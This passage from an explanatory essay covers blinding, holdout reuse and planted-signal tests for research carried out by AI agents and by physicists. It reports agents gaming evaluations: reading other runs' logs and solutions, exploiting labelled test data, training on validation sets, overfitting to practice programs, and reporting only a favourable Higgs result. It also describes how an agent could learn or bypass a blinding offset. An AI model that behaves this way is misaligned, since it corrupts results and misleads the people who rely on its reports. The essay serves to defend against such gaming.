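One of the analyses measured how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau leptons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. The data came from CMS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The result is a signal strength, where 1 means the rate the standard theory predicts and 0 means no signal. CMS physicists had already published a value of 1.01 ± 0.41 for the same decay.

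The agents' first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. An agent traced the low value to the background from pairs of top quarks. For the fit, the agents had taken the size of this background from simulation and let it vary by an arbitrary 35%. They had also measured it directly in a separate set of events rich in top quarks, but had not used that measurement. With the measurement included, the background came out at 0.653 ± 0.078 times the simulated amount, and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

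The correction may well be sound. A measurement is a better basis for a background estimate than an arbitrary range, and this one came from events outside the signal region. As with the cuts the LUX team added late, the search data prompted the change but did not determine its size. With a smaller background, more of the observed events are attributed to the Higgs boson, so the signal strength rose, as expected.

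Still, blinding is meant to guard against this kind of change. The range of 35% would have been just as arbitrary if the first fit had given 1.0, but the agent might then have had no reason to question it. The value of 0.34 was not a sign of an error either, since it is only 0.55 standard deviations below 1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that low 29% of the time. Other assumptions could also have changed the result. For example, the largest background, from Z bosons, had an uncertainty of 10–15% because the user's prompt asked for that. Stopping bias may have kept the agent from ever examining assumptions like this one.

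The agents also wrote a short paper on the measurement. It gives only the second value and says it lands "directly on" the published one. With uncertainties this large, an unbiased result would come that close only about one time in eight, so the match is partly luck. Moreno and colleagues are more careful. They report both values, warn against reading much into the agreement, and advise human reviewers to check how far a result depends on such background assumptions.

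The agents could have made this correction while still blind, because the top-quark measurement needed no data from the signal region. A checklist item requiring the fit to use every available background measurement would probably have been enough.

The 10% stage may also have revealed more than it should have. The agents' paper gives the final uncertainty as 0.23 statistical and 1.10 systematic. Only the statistical part has to grow when there is less data. With a tenth of the events, it would be about 0.73, and the total would rise only from 1.13 to about 1.3. On these figures, the agents could learn almost as much about the signal strength before approval as after it. A separate breakdown by Moreno and colleagues implies a larger statistical part, in which case the sample revealed less.

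The agents did not always adjust their results to match expectations. When Moreno and colleagues gave the same Higgs prompt to another model, Claude Fable 5, it reported a slightly negative signal strength. In a different analysis, the agents reported a Z boson width 3.4 standard deviations below the published value.

### Telling an agent not to look

JFC blinds its agents with a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". But Moreno and colleagues found that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, such as a rule about font sizes in plots. An agent could also break the blinding rule unintentionally, for example by plotting a whole file to check its format.

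Agents also find information that nobody meant to give them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent used a shared version-control database to read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution. Others twice saved notes for future runs. The rules had not explicitly forbidden any of this. The researchers responded with a "structural, not instructional" remedy, giving each run a fresh copy of the project that contained only the training data, with no test set on the disk. Similarly, in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent that could not generate the data it needed looked for a folder left by an earlier run.

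Clear instructions help. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of 13 agents on 34 tasks in which users kept pressing the agent to raise its score on a public file of labelled data. The researchers found 403 runs that exploited the labels, and an explicit instruction not to use them removed most of this behaviour. Removing most of it is still a weak guarantee for blinding, because an agent that has seen the answer once cannot be blinded again unless someone restarts it without that memory.

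The people around the agent may need blinding as well, since Allen and Peterson showed that a few words about what the user hopes to find can shift an agent's estimate. In *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran laboratory measurements to work out how the atom-thick carbon layers in two graphene devices were stacked. A human expert had already measured the devices, and the team kept the expert's conclusions from both the agent and its operator. After the agent reached a conclusion on the first device, the operator asked it for a more detailed measurement. The operator did not know the expert's answer, so this request could not have steered the agent towards it.

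The agent agreed with the expert on both devices. This is weak evidence of its skill, because it chose from two possible answers for one device and three for the other, so guessing would match the expert on both one time in six. But the arrangement is easy to copy, and the answers could not have been in the language model's training data, because only the expert had determined how these devices were stacked.

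### Answers the model already knows

Removing files does not remove what a model learned in training. The Higgs prompt even named two CMS publications on the same decay. A secret offset protects an agent that knows the published value, just as it protects a physicist, if the agent calculates its result. The agent could instead report the value it remembers or build that value into its code.

One response is to forbid agents from using results they remember. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests whether agents can predict the outcomes of published experiments. Its rules ban any use of the original study, including results reconstructed from memory, and agents must disclose any result they notice themselves recalling. The researchers can check web searches, which go through audited tools. They cannot check memory in the same way, so that part of the rule depends on the agent noticing and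 admitting what it remembers.

Another response is to change the answer. Several of the physicists behind JFC did this in a later benchmark, *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). An agent develops its analysis on one simulated data set. The benchmark then freezes the code and runs it offline on other data sets with different hidden values. In one of these, the Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 gigaelectronvolts instead of the real 125. A program that always reported a remembered value scored less than 1% of what an expert's analysis scored.

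A team can vary the true value in simulations like these, unlike in real data. Before unblinding, the team could run an agent's frozen code on such simulations to check that the code responds to the data and does not simply return a familiar number.

The problem is smallest when no published answer exists. In another JFC analysis, the agents measured a pattern of particle emissions that nobody had measured before in electron–positron collisions. According to the agents' paper, they finalized all their corrections before unblinding and changed none afterwards.

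### Hiding names

When an agent compares genes or companies, their names can prompt it to recall facts that are not in the data. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) measures this effect by running the same task with and without names. A program replaces each name with a code such as Gene_088, uses the same code in every table and shuffles the rows. The analyst also removes or rescales other columns that could reveal a name. The model ranks the coded and named lists in separate sessions, and the analyst compares the two rankings.

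Cuccarese asked Claude to pick the 20 best drug targets from 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers, using only the data supplied. Hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 on average. In a similar test on about 500 large American companies, it changed 35% of the top 20 stocks.

In colorectal cancer, for example, the model ranked the gene KRAS first when it could see the name, and it cited existing drugs that block KRAS, although the data did not mention any drugs. It ranked the same gene fifth when the name was replaced with Gene_088.

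This is better evidence than the percentages that the model used its memory. Language models give different answers from one run to the next, and Cuccarese made only one comparison per cancer, with one model. He did not compare two runs under the same condition, so it is unclear how much of the 16% is ordinary variation. The stock test is somewhat stronger, because Cuccarese repeated it five times and some companies kept moving in the same direction. The blinding was also incomplete, because the data still gave Gene_088's mutation frequency as 42.1%, and Cuccarese notes that 42% effectively identifies KRAS in this cancer.

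Cuccarese claims only that comparing the blinded and unblinded rankings shows how much the names affect them, not that the blinded rankings are better. Both sets of rankings included all the approved drug targets, so the comparison cannot show which method is more accurate.

Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, used decisions with known outcomes, which let them measure accuracy. They asked Claude Opus 5 whether each of 286 gene-disease pairs had led to a drug programme that advanced beyond phase 2 clinical trials, and gave it a file of mostly genetic evidence for each pair.

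| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and evidence | 0.783 |
| Evidence with names hidden | 0.531 |
| Names without evidence | 0.836 |

Without names, the model scored hardly better than the 0.521 it would have got by always giving the more common answer. It did best with no evidence at all. It had probably read about many of the outcomes. When Brilli and Georgila asked it to recall the record instead of predicting, its answers matched its predictions 94% of the time. It also partly recalled how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, which nobody could work out from biology.

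However, Brilli and Georgila caution that hiding a gene's name also keeps the model from using knowledge of the gene's function, which a scientist could legitimately use. The drop of 25 percentage points therefore does not measure memorised outcomes alone. They tried replacing each name with a description of the gene's function, but the model could identify the gene from 114 of 120 descriptions.

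Because the evidence was weak, the low blinded score does not show that the model reasoned badly either. A simple statistical model trained on the genetic data alone scored 0.495, so even a perfect reasoner might not have done much better than 0.531.

Names matter less when the data clearly support one answer. In another test, Brilli and Georgila asked questions about scientific papers and supplied the relevant passage. Accuracy was 0.990 with or without names. When they blacked out every word except the names, hiding the names too lowered accuracy by 13.5 points. Cuccarese saw a similar pattern, with the smallest changes for cancers in which a few genes clearly stood out and the largest for one with ambiguous data. Research often deals with ambiguous data, so an agent's memory is likely to have the most influence where a new result is most needed. Running the task with and without names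 and investigating the differences is safer than trusting either version alone.

### Swapping the labels of two training methods

In machine learning, an agent often compares methods that it wrote itself, so hiding their names achieves little. A separate program can hide the result instead, using a secret sign and offset like those in the KTeV experiment. Take again the invented test of a new training schedule for an image classifier, in which a disappointing first score led the agent to look for bugs. With blinding, it has no meaningful score to react to:

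1. The program tosses a coin to decide which schedule to call A and which B. It also draws a secret offset, typically several percentage points in size, when the agent expects a gain of about one point at most.
2. It publishes a hash of these secrets combined with a random string, so that nobody can change them later or find them by trying likely values. *SlowLab* used such hashes to commit to its secret random seeds.
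3. The agent submits its code. The program trains both schedules with ten seeds and returns, for each seed, A's accuracy minus B's plus the offset.
4. The agent checks the code for both schedules equally thoroughly, fixes any bugs and resubmits it.
5. When the agent declares the code finished, the program freezes it, removes the offset, restores the labels and applies the threshold in the plan.

*CONFIRM* (2026), a framework for analysing brain scans, divides the work similarly. Once the analysis plan is frozen, ordinary code calculates every number, and the language model only drafts the summary.

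Suppose that B is the new schedule and the offset is 3.40. The agent sees only the middle column of this table.

| Code | Average returned to the agent | True gain from the new schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.19 | 0.21 |
| Warm-up bug fixed | 2.82 | 0.58 |
| Warm-up and image-resizing bugs fixed | 3.00 | 0.40 |

The agent can see that the first fix moved the result by 0.37 points, but not whether the gain rose or fell. If A were the new schedule and the offset were 2.98, the gain would have fallen from 0.21 to −0.16. Blinding doesn't change the spread between seeds, so the agent can still estimate the uncertainty and notice a failed run. It cannot see that the second version has passed the threshold of 0.5, so it has no reason to stop there. It goes on to check the baseline and finds the image-resizing bug. The final gain is 0.40, which does not support the hypothesis. The agent also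 doesn't need fresh seeds, because it never saw the true results for these.

The agent may soon work out which schedule each label refers to. Fixing a bug in the new schedule should make it more accurate, and the returned number fell, so the agent can guess that B is the new schedule. This does limited harm because the offset still hides whether the gain has passed the threshold.

It would be worse if the agent learned the offset, which it can do by submitting the same schedule as both A and B with the same seeds. The true difference is then zero, so the program returns the offset itself. The program could draw a new offset for every submission, but then the agent could not tell how much each fix changed the result. A compromise is to keep one offset, allow only a few submissions, and log them all so that a reviewer can spot identical pairs.

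The agent could also bypass the program by training both schedules itself and comparing them on the validation images. Once it registers the plan, it should therefore be able to run full training only through the program. The program should also withhold detailed training logs, because the learning rate alone would show which schedule is which. Withholding them makes bugs harder to find, but the agent can still test its code on a handful of images, too few to show which schedule is better.

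## Reusing test data across thousands of experiments

In the invented classifier experiment, the blinding program allows only a few submissions because each answer reveals some of the hidden information. The same problem affects a holdout, which is data that researchers keep out of development and use to check whether a finding generalises. A holdout gives an unbiased answer the first time an agent uses it, but its answers become less and less reliable if the agent runs thousands more experiments and uses earlier scores to design each one.

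### Why a holdout wears out

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an agent submits a classifier that guesses at random. Its true accuracy is 50%, but its score varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the agent submits 1,000 such classifiers, the best will probably score about 55%, which is 3.2 standard errors above 50%.

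If the agent chooses all its classifiers before seeing any scores, a statistician can correct for how many there are. For 1,000 classifiers, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that every score is within 7.3 percentage points of the classifier's true accuracy. For a million, the margin grows only to 9.4 points.

This correction fails in adaptive data analysis, where earlier results influence later choices. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. A participant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The vote adds up their small advantages on the test questions. The table shows roughly what would happen with 1,000 questions.

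| Random submissions | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

On new questions, every classifier in the table would score about 50%. The vote reaches 71% after 1,000 submissions even though only the final one uses earlier scores. An agent could do something similar without meaning to attack the test set, for example by combining the features or models that scored best on it.

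*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if researchers fix their questions in advance, the amount of data they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If they choose questions adaptively and receive exact averages as answers, it can grow in direct proportion to the number of questions, which is no better than collecting a fresh sample for each one.

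### A holdout that answers with noise

The same group designed a program called Thresholdout to make reuse safer, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through the program. A query asks for an average over the records, such as the share that a classifier gets right. Before the first query, someone sets a threshold, a noise level and a budget. The program then works as follows:

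1. It adds random noise to the threshold and keeps the result secret.
2. When a query arrives, it checks the budget. If nothing is left, it refuses to answer.
3. It calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout, and compares the difference with the secret threshold, adding fresh noise to each comparison.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training value.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added, spends one unit of the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.

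If the threshold is four percentage points and a classifier scores 63% on the training data and 61% on the holdout, the program will probably return 63%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the holdout score is 50% instead, the program returns a value close to 50% and uses one unit of the budget. The budget therefore limits how often the analyst can overfit the training data, but not how many queries they can make.

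The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a database. A program is differentially private if changing any single record barely alters the probability of any output. This also limits overfitting, because an analysis overfits when it depends on accidental details of particular records, and the program's answers reveal very little about any one record. Anything the analyst calculates from the answers, including the next query, is also differentially private. The protection is stronger when 2B/(σn) is smaller, where B is the budget, σ the noise level and n the number of holdout records.

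Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out. For m queries, this requires a holdout of at least

n = constant × B × ln(m/β) / τ²

records. A second version of the bound grows roughly with √B instead of B. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, doubling the holdout roughly squares the number of safe queries, as long as the budget stays the same. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as much data.

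To demonstrate the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes. The labels were also random, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training data, and combined their votes in a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets. Thresholdout prevented this error. In another simulation, where 20 attributes carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

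These simulations used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so they do not test the guarantee itself. With the constants in the proof, answering 1,000 queries to within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, takes about 69 million holdout records. Using a fresh sample for every query would take about 2.1 million in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for practical use, but Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) tightened several such bounds in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* and still found that they beat fresh samples only when both the data set and the number of queries are large.

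One reason is that the bounds must hold even when an analyst is trying to overfit. Rogers and colleagues therefore propose Guess and Check, in which the analyst supplies an estimate with a margin of error and a program checks both against the holdout. The margins widen only after a guess fails. In their tests, this worked better than using fresh samples, even with modest amounts of data.

### Leaderboards that report less

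A simpler way to protect a holdout is to report only clear improvements. In the Ladder, a leaderboard that Blum and Hardt propose, participants get a new score only if a submission beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. Participants then learn almost nothing from most random guesses, and each lucky improvement makes the next one harder. When Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on 4,000 labels, scores became badly biased on an ordinary leaderboard but only slightly biased on the Ladder. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a competition on the contest website Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, so the Ladder did not disrupt them, but there had been little overfitting for it to prevent.

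*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version on research agents. A program answered each submission with only "improved" or "not improved", and stopped after 50 submissions or seven improvements. By the seventh improvement, there are at most about 14 million sequences of replies an agent could have received. The training data and the replies determine the agent's model, so there are at most that many possible models, and the ordinary correction for many comparisons applies. With 5,000 validation items, the margin of error is 4.7 points at the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 at the first. On all eight tasks, agents that received only these replies did at least as well on separate holdout data as agents that saw full scores.

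Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same idea to systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Under their method, REUSE, the system receives only the decision to accept or reject each modification, and acceptance requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. Suppose the system proposes eight modifications per round, the old and new versions differ on 10% of 10,000 test tasks, and the permitted risk of any false acceptance is 5%. By their formula, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2 points in the first round. By round 200, after five acceptances, an improvement has to be about 3.2 points to be reliably detected.

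One experiment compared REUSE with other rules for accepting changes. In each 200-round search, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. These false acceptances did little harm to the final classifiers, since REUSE's results were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. They would matter much more if an agent reported each accepted change as a finding.

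Limits like these have to apply to everyone who uses the test set, combined. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten agents that share their results are like one participant with ten accounts, so a budget of 50 queries per agent allows 500 in total.

### Opening a test set once

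The strictest limit is to query the test data only once. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had Claude Code search for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent could edit one script, while a fixed program scored every version on data up to 2016 and a log recorded every attempt. Shin assembled the holdout, which covered 2017 to 2025, only after three separate searches had ended. The table gives the forecast errors relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

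| Search | Experiments | Error on search data | Error on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three searches appeared to succeed, but the method from the third did worse than the simple average on later, held-out data. The other two methods still beat the average, but by less than before. The holdout contained only 36 quarters, and neither improvement was statistically significant. Using a test set only once avoids the bias from reuse but doesn't make up for a small sample.

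A researcher who wants to continue after opening the test set needs new data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that freezes each new version of an agent before collecting a fresh sample to test it. This keeps the statistics simple, but the amount of data needed grows with every claim.

Researchers who reuse a test set can at least publish the number of queries. Readers can see from Shin's log that the three results came from 661 experiments. But they can't correct a score from that number alone. In the earlier example, 1,000 submissions could raise a worthless classifier's score by five points or by 21, depending on how the agent used the answers, so the log should also record what the agent saw after each query. In the classifier experiment from the earlier sections, the agent could receive yes-or-no replies on the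 validation images while it develops the schedule, and the program could reserve the 10,000 sealed images for the decision rule in the plan.

### How much reuse harms in practice

The attack on leaderboards is possible, but researchers rarely behave like the attacker. A 2019 analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little overfitting to reused test sets, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle competitions in 2015 as clear evidence of it. In another 2019 study, researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that the field had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but most improvements on the old test sets carried over to the new ones.

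Bertran and colleagues suggest that reusing test data does little harm because successful methods can be described briefly, and a short description has little room for details of individual test items. To test this, they had Claude agents develop models for tasks such as image classification and language modelling, in some cases over several hundred rounds. The agents saw full validation scores, but their models performed about as well on separate holdout data as on the validation data. A new agent then tried to reproduce each improved model from the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. It came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, in 38 of 41 cases.

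Bertran and colleagues also made overfitting easy by letting the agents read the validation data and telling them to maximise validation performance "at all costs". For several tasks, the researchers also made the validation set smaller or added incorrect labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained its model on validation examples. New agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce these gains. It is unclear how much each condition contributed, but restricting access to the validation data would have prevented agents from training on it, which was the most direct form of cheating.

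Agents in machine-learning competitions have shown larger losses. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing an agent's final solution by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain overstates the harm from reuse, because choosing by test score also favours solutions that were lucky on the test data.

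Hambardzumyan and colleagues then compared two ways of scoring solutions in 30 Kaggle competitions. In one, agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores. In the other, a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data. The table gives the average percentage of competitors that the agents' final solutions would have beaten.

| Scoring during the search | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
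|---|---|---|
| By the agents | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| By a separate program | 71.8% | 76.0% |

When the agents scored their own solutions, they gained nothing from two more days of work. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. An agent could prefer a solution because it was tested on an easy split of the data, or because a bug in the scoring code gave it a perfect score. Their main evidence is that, when the separate program did the scoring, choosing the final solution on data the search had never used was hardly better than choosing it on the reused data.

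This explanation is convincing for their system, but noise and reuse are not really competing explanations. The best of 1,000 worthless classifiers also comes out on top because of noise, and a longer search makes a lucky score more likely. The separate program changed several things at once, including who calculated the score and whether all solutions were tested on the same data, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most.

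A gap between development and test scores can also have causes other than reuse. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, accounts for this by comparing agents with fixed reference designs. In one task, agents running on six models designed concrete buildings. From the development cases to the hidden cases, their scores fell by 0.107 more on the benchmark's scale than the scores of the best-known designs did (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this difference was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases. Without the reference designs, the agents' whole drop might have looked like overfitting.

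Agents can tailor their work too closely to practice cases even when they haven't overused held-out test data. In one task from the same benchmark, an agent had to speed up MicroPython, a version of the Python programming language for small devices. It added shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core of the software, and it measured speed only on those programs. Testing on a few unfamiliar programs would probably have exposed the problem.

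Even a modest gap can affect which solution an agent chooses. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that validation scores identified the solution that did better on test data only 72.2% of the time, and attributed the errors to overfitting and differences between the data sets. An agent therefore needs more evidence than a slightly higher validation score to choose between two similar methods, even if the average harm from reuse is small.

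### Errors that no holdout can detect

A holdout cannot reveal an error, such as leakage, that affects it in the same way as the development data. In the cancer study that counted human DNA as bacteria, a holdout drawn from the adjusted counts would also have leaked the type of cancer, so the classifiers would still have looked accurate.

Agents can also receive the answers through a side channel. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the reports on failed cases included the expected answers, so a better score could come from a better algorithm or from more memorised answers. For their next experiment, the researchers removed these answers and scored the final programs themselves on 107 recordings that the agents had never seen. A model's memory of its training data is another side channel, and it causes the same problem for blinding. Shin notes that the model may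 have known how the economy developed after 2016.

A test score also cannot show that an agent answered the right question. Shin had asked for a rule for tuning one forecasting method and told the agent not to combine it with others. The second search ended with a different kind of method, which ranked the forecasters and corrected their biases. It did best on the holdout, which measured only forecast errors. Shin could see from the log when the search had departed from the task.

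Finally, the world can change after researchers collect their data. In Shin's holdout, the simple average of forecasts had a typical error of 2.98 percentage points, but only 1.12 without the four quarters of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the economy. A holdout that ended in 2019 would not have shown this increase in error, even if the agent had used it only once.

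## Planted signals and known answers

Researchers can look for faults that a holdout misses by running their method on data for which someone else knows the right answer. They can plant an artificial signal, which the method should find, or use a null dataset, which contains no effect and in which the method should find nothing. They can also repeat a published measurement and see whether they get the known result.

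Each test can miss faults that another would catch. A program that reports effects everywhere will find a planted signal, but it will fail on a null dataset. A program with a wrong sign or unit can pass on a null dataset, because neither error changes a result of zero, but it will get the direction or size of a planted signal wrong.

Gravitational-wave physicists plant signals either in the recorded data or in the detector itself, by pushing on its mirrors. The second method tests the instrument as well as the code. *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates* (2026) reports a search for steady waves from spinning neutron stars that found four of five signals planted by pushing on the mirrors. The simulated star behind the fifth was slowing down too fast for the search, so the miss revealed a limit of the method, not a bug. To create a null dataset,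 physicists can shift one detector's record in time relative to another's. A real wave reaches both detectors at almost the same time, so any match in the shifted data must be chance.

Comparison with a known result can expose faults that nobody thought to plant. Moreno and colleagues compared nine of their agents' measurements with published values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was too low, and in their report the agents traced this to an imperfect correction for lost events at some collision energies. Agreement means little, however, when the uncertainty is large. The agents' value for the strength of the strong nuclear force was 9.8% too low, but it passed because its uncertainty was about 17%.

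### LIGO's false discovery

In 2010, before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave, LIGO and its European partner Virgo used a planted signal to test hundreds of scientists as well as their software. Everyone knew which four people could plant signals, but "we didn't know what, when, or whether", spokeswoman Gabriela González says in *Certainty is a contact sport*. The four sealed the answer in an envelope.

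An earlier exercise went partly wrong. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the team planted a signal while the ground was shaking at the Louisiana detector, and a data-quality rule excluded that period from the main search. The analysts learned about the planted signal before they had looked through the excluded events, so they could not test how they would investigate a candidate without knowing whether it was real.

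On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up a strong signal. LIGO recounts that scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute and sent alerts to several telescopes. They named it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. According to Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, they spent six months checking the hardware and developing new analysis tools, and the data passed every test.

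The analysts estimated from time-shifted data that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. But *Gravitational Waves* (2012) reports that when they left the Big Dog's own trace at the Hanford detector out of the shifted data, they found no chance match as significant as the Big Dog, so they could not calculate an accurate rate.

The collaborations wrote a paper reporting the first direct detection, and a separate committee checked the work. Everyone then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, Jay Marx, LIGO's director, revealed that the signal was artificial when he opened the envelope in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, with another 100 watching by video.

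The analysts had found the signal but described it wrongly. They thought it came from two black holes, but the planted signal represented a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the scientists traced both discrepancies to the software that had produced the signal, which used an outdated model of the waves and had a sign error in the signal for one detector. Once they allowed for these problems, the analysis gave the right answers.

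The sign error came to light only because the analysis did not contain the same error. If it had, the analysts would have recovered the intended position and the test would have seemed to succeed. People who plant signals should therefore share as little code as possible with the people who look for them.

Recovering one planted signal reveals little about how many others a search would miss. The exercise was more useful as a rehearsal. According to LIGO (2017), it made the collaboration agree for the first time on how much evidence a discovery would need. Nautilus explains that it helps to settle this in a drill because emotions run high and reputations are at stake when a real discovery seems close.

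After its first real detections, LIGO planted similar signals to check that the analysis could recover them. One had a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.1 at Hanford instead of the expected 22.1. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) attributes this to a loud burst of noise at the other detector shortly afterwards.

Planted signals also need permanent records. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed old LIGO data in *GW070605* and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. The candidate turned out to be an artificial signal missing from every list of planted signals. They confirmed this using non-public records of the devices that move LIGO's mirrors, so an outsider could not have made the same check.

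### Artificial particles in a dark matter search

LZ, the successor to the LUX dark matter experiment, also adds artificial events to its data, mainly to hide the number of real ones. Physicists call this "salting". A particle that hits the detector's liquid xenon produces a flash of light, and the electrons it frees produce a second flash when they reach the surface. The team makes an artificial event by pairing real flashes from calibration data that the analysts cannot see. It limits the number of artificial events to what LZ's earlier results allow for real dark matter, as Brás (2025) explains in *Latest results from the LUX ZEPLIN Experiment*. If there were many more, analysts could guess that some were artificial.

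*Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent search in which the team expected, with 90% probability, that between zero and three artificial events would survive the cuts. After finalising the analysis, the team learned that one lay in the region it was searching and had passed all the cuts. This is reassuring, but a single event is far too few to measure how often the cuts reject real particles. The team used calibration data and simulations for that.

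LZ's data also contain a natural null dataset. Electrons take at most about a millisecond to reach the surface, so two flashes further apart than that cannot come from one particle. *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier search, the cuts aimed at accidental pairs removed 99.5% of these events. Akerib and colleagues used such events to estimate that accidental pairs accounted for about 6.6 of the 19 events observed.

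### A test that every fit passed

The JFC system blinds AI agents while they analyse collider data. Before unblinding, its checklist requires the agents to show that their fit recovers planted signals. But in the Higgs analysis, one fault was in a tool for judging the fit.

A goodness-of-fit test measures how well a model describes the data. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a disagreement at least as large as the observed one if the model were correct. An agent wrote its own version of the test, with an error that gave a p-value of about 0.99 for every fit. The agent later replaced it with a standard test, which compares the model with one flexible enough to match every data point exactly. The p-value for the main fit dropped to 0.065, and a separate program reproduced this figure. The fit still narrowly passed the usual threshold of 0.05.

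The planted signals could not have revealed this error, because a fit can recover a signal correctly even if the tool that evaluates the fit is broken. The p-values were a clue, because for correct models they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value of 0.99 or more should occur only once in 100 fits, and three independent fits should all score that high only once in a million.

Testing the tool on a deliberately bad fit would have exposed the error. Suppose a model predicts 100 events in each of ten bins, and the agent compares it with artificial data that has 120 events in five bins and 80 in the others. The total is still 1,000, but every bin is two standard deviations from the prediction. This gives a χ² of 10 × 2², or 40, for ten degrees of freedom, and a p-value of about 0.00002. A tool that returns a p-value of 0.99 for this data is broken. None of the seven conditions on JFC's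 checklist requires a test like this.

### A procedure for a research agent

The invented classifier experiment compares an old and a new training schedule on 10,000 images, using ten pairs of training runs. Once the agent has frozen its code, but before unblinding, a separate program could test the analysis as follows:

1. It shuffles the labels by tossing a coin for each pair to decide which run counts as the new schedule. The analysis should find no effect. The program repeats this with new tosses.
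2. It plants an effect in the shuffled data. For each run now labelled as the old schedule, it picks 100 images that the run classified correctly and changes the answers to wrong ones. This raises the true gain from zero to exactly one percentage point, which the 95% interval should contain in about 95% of trials.
3. It gives every checking tool an input that should fail. The goodness-of-fit test gets the bad data described above, the leakage checker gets a training set containing a test image, and the program that compares file hashes gets a file with one altered character.

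The program reports only how many trials failed, because detailed results could help the agent work out the hidden gain.

A false alarm is a shuffled trial in which the analysis supports the hypothesis, and a miss is a planted trial in which it does not. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. The table applies to both false alarms and misses.

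| Trials | Failures seen | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 8.3% |

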